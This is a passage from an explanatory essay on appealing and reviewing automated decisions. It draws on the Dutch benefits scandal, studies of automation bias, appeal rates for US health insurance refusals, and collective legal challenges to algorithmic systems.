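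The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, after it had decided to compensate the victims. About 44,000 people received 30,000 euros or more. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the recipients weren't victims. The scheme covered parents whose payments had stopped without a warning letter. The administration had records of the letters it had sent, but according to these sources the responsible ministers wouldn't let staff check those records. The ministry didn't explicitly deny this, and said it couldn't give a number without reassessing every file.

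If NRC's sources are right, the state first ignored the parents' evidence and later ignored its own records. After what had happened, it was reasonable to give parents the benefit of the doubt where the records were unclear, but refusing to look at the records is harder to defend. The refusal also didn't end the disputes. By early September 2024 the authorities had received about 12,000 objections within the compensation scheme and settled only 3,600, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024).

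### Whether reviewers catch a model's mistakes

A person with authority to change a decision also has to notice that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

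*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to display wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

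One plausible reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had a second source of information, since they knew the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a larger review that combined the results of 106 experiments, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help on tasks where the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

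This suggests that our loan officer would add little by rereading the same three features and judging whether 0.80 looks right, but should help much more by reading the hospital letter, which was not among the model's inputs.

Most of this research concerns people making an initial decision with a recommendation in front of them. Someone hearing an appeal also has an objection to consider, which should make a mistake easier to find. But a reviewer may be reluctant to contradict a colleague, and the inquiry found that Dutch officials doubted that parents were acting in good faith.

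A bank could test the officers who review its appeals by mixing 50 refusals it knows are wrong into their ordinary cases and counting how many they reverse. If they reversed only five, the bank would know that its appeals process wasn't working, regardless of its written policy. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop on government AI, similarly advises agencies to stress-test their procedures for challenges on realistic cases before they launch a system.

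### Whether appeals make decisions seem fairer

Researchers have also asked whether people regard a decision as fairer if they can appeal, with conflicting results. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 267 participants judged loan decisions from descriptions. These varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a person oversaw the system and whether the applicant could appeal. Explanations made participants think better of the information the applicant received, and the chance to appeal made them think better of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect, although a later study in the same dissertation found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer.

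Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, a large online experiment about content moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. This may be partly because many participants used their appeals to dispute the goal of moderating content or the use of automation, which reviewing one post again can't resolve.

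In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and three colleagues asked people to choose between different ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. One reason they gave for considering a process fair was that it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome, so their judgements of fairness depended partly on the outcome they expected.

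These experiments measure opinions about imagined decisions, and those opinions are a poor guide to whether an appeal works. A friendly hearing might have impressed Idaho's participants even though the hearing officer couldn't change their budgets. A bank whose customers say they are satisfied with its appeals would still need to check how often it had corrected a mistake.

### How few people appeal

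American health insurers have to report how often people appeal their refusals to cover treatment. KFF, a health policy research group, analysed the federal data on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*). Doctors often need these plans' approval before they treat a patient. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed.

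Appeals are even rarer in plans bought on the federal insurance marketplace. In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered. Some insurers use learned models, but neither dataset records whether a model took part in a decision, so the data can't show whether appeals against a model's decisions succeed more or less often than other appeals.

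A reversal rate of 81.7% does not prove that most refusals were wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a good case, and an appeal may include a document that the first request left out. The bigger unknown is how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. Insurers reversed about 306,000 refusals in 2023, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If just 11% of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, they outnumbered the mistakes corrected on appeal.

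People have many reasons not to object. Lyons and colleagues' paper on contestability lists cost, time and not knowing one's rights as barriers to going to court. It also describes Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had trouble finding out how to start, and some never got a reply. These obstacles are often hardest to deal with for people who have the most to lose, as Idaho's participants did.

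An organisation can estimate how many errors its appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions. If an insurer reviewed 400 and found 80 wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 20%, give or take about four percentage points. This takes far less work than reviewing millions of files, and it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The sample would identify only 80 of the people affected, so the insurer would then have to look for the remaining mistakes.

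### Challenges on behalf of many people

Reviewing a single case, however carefully, can't reveal some faults. In Idaho, 16 people represented everyone in the programme, and their lawyers could afford to examine how the department had built the formula. By 2016 the lawyers' fees had passed $400,000, which the court ordered the state to pay. A participant who had lost a few thousand dollars couldn't have paid for that alone.

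Regulators can also bring such challenges. Stewart cites a $365,000 settlement in 2023 between the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law and iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. A rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which could have many explanations, but the agency could compare the results of many applicants and see that the rejected ones were older.

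But a collective challenge is slow, and it can't settle every individual case. Fixing Idaho's formula wouldn't establish whether K.C. needs somebody with her at night. Stewart makes the same point about audits. If an auditor finds that a hiring system disadvantages one group by 3%, a rejected member of that group still can't tell whether she should have got the job. People need a way to raise their own circumstances as well as someone to review the whole system.

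Each can also make the other more effective if somebody keeps track of the objections. The Dutch ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose childcare payments the administration had stopped. The minister who took over that autumn regarded their case as isolated and did not recognise until 2019 that the same thing had happened elsewhere. If the administration had sorted objections by cause, it could have noticed much earlier that parents in unrelated cases were losing a year's allowance over small errors.

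Our bank could do this easily. When it corrects the applicant's income, it should also find out how the digits got swapped and search for other files with the same mistake. Those borrowers may not know that anything is wrong.

Organisations can also prevent some disputes when they buy a system. The workshop reported in Lawfare recommended that government contracts require vendors to support challenges, and that agencies stop vendors from using trade secrets to obstruct them. It also recommended that people be able to present relevant facts that the automated process had left out. Idaho's second attempt shows why the contract matters. The group that compared the possible assessments included the participants' lawyers, yet apparently nobody asked whether the manual could be made public until after the state had chosen an assessment.
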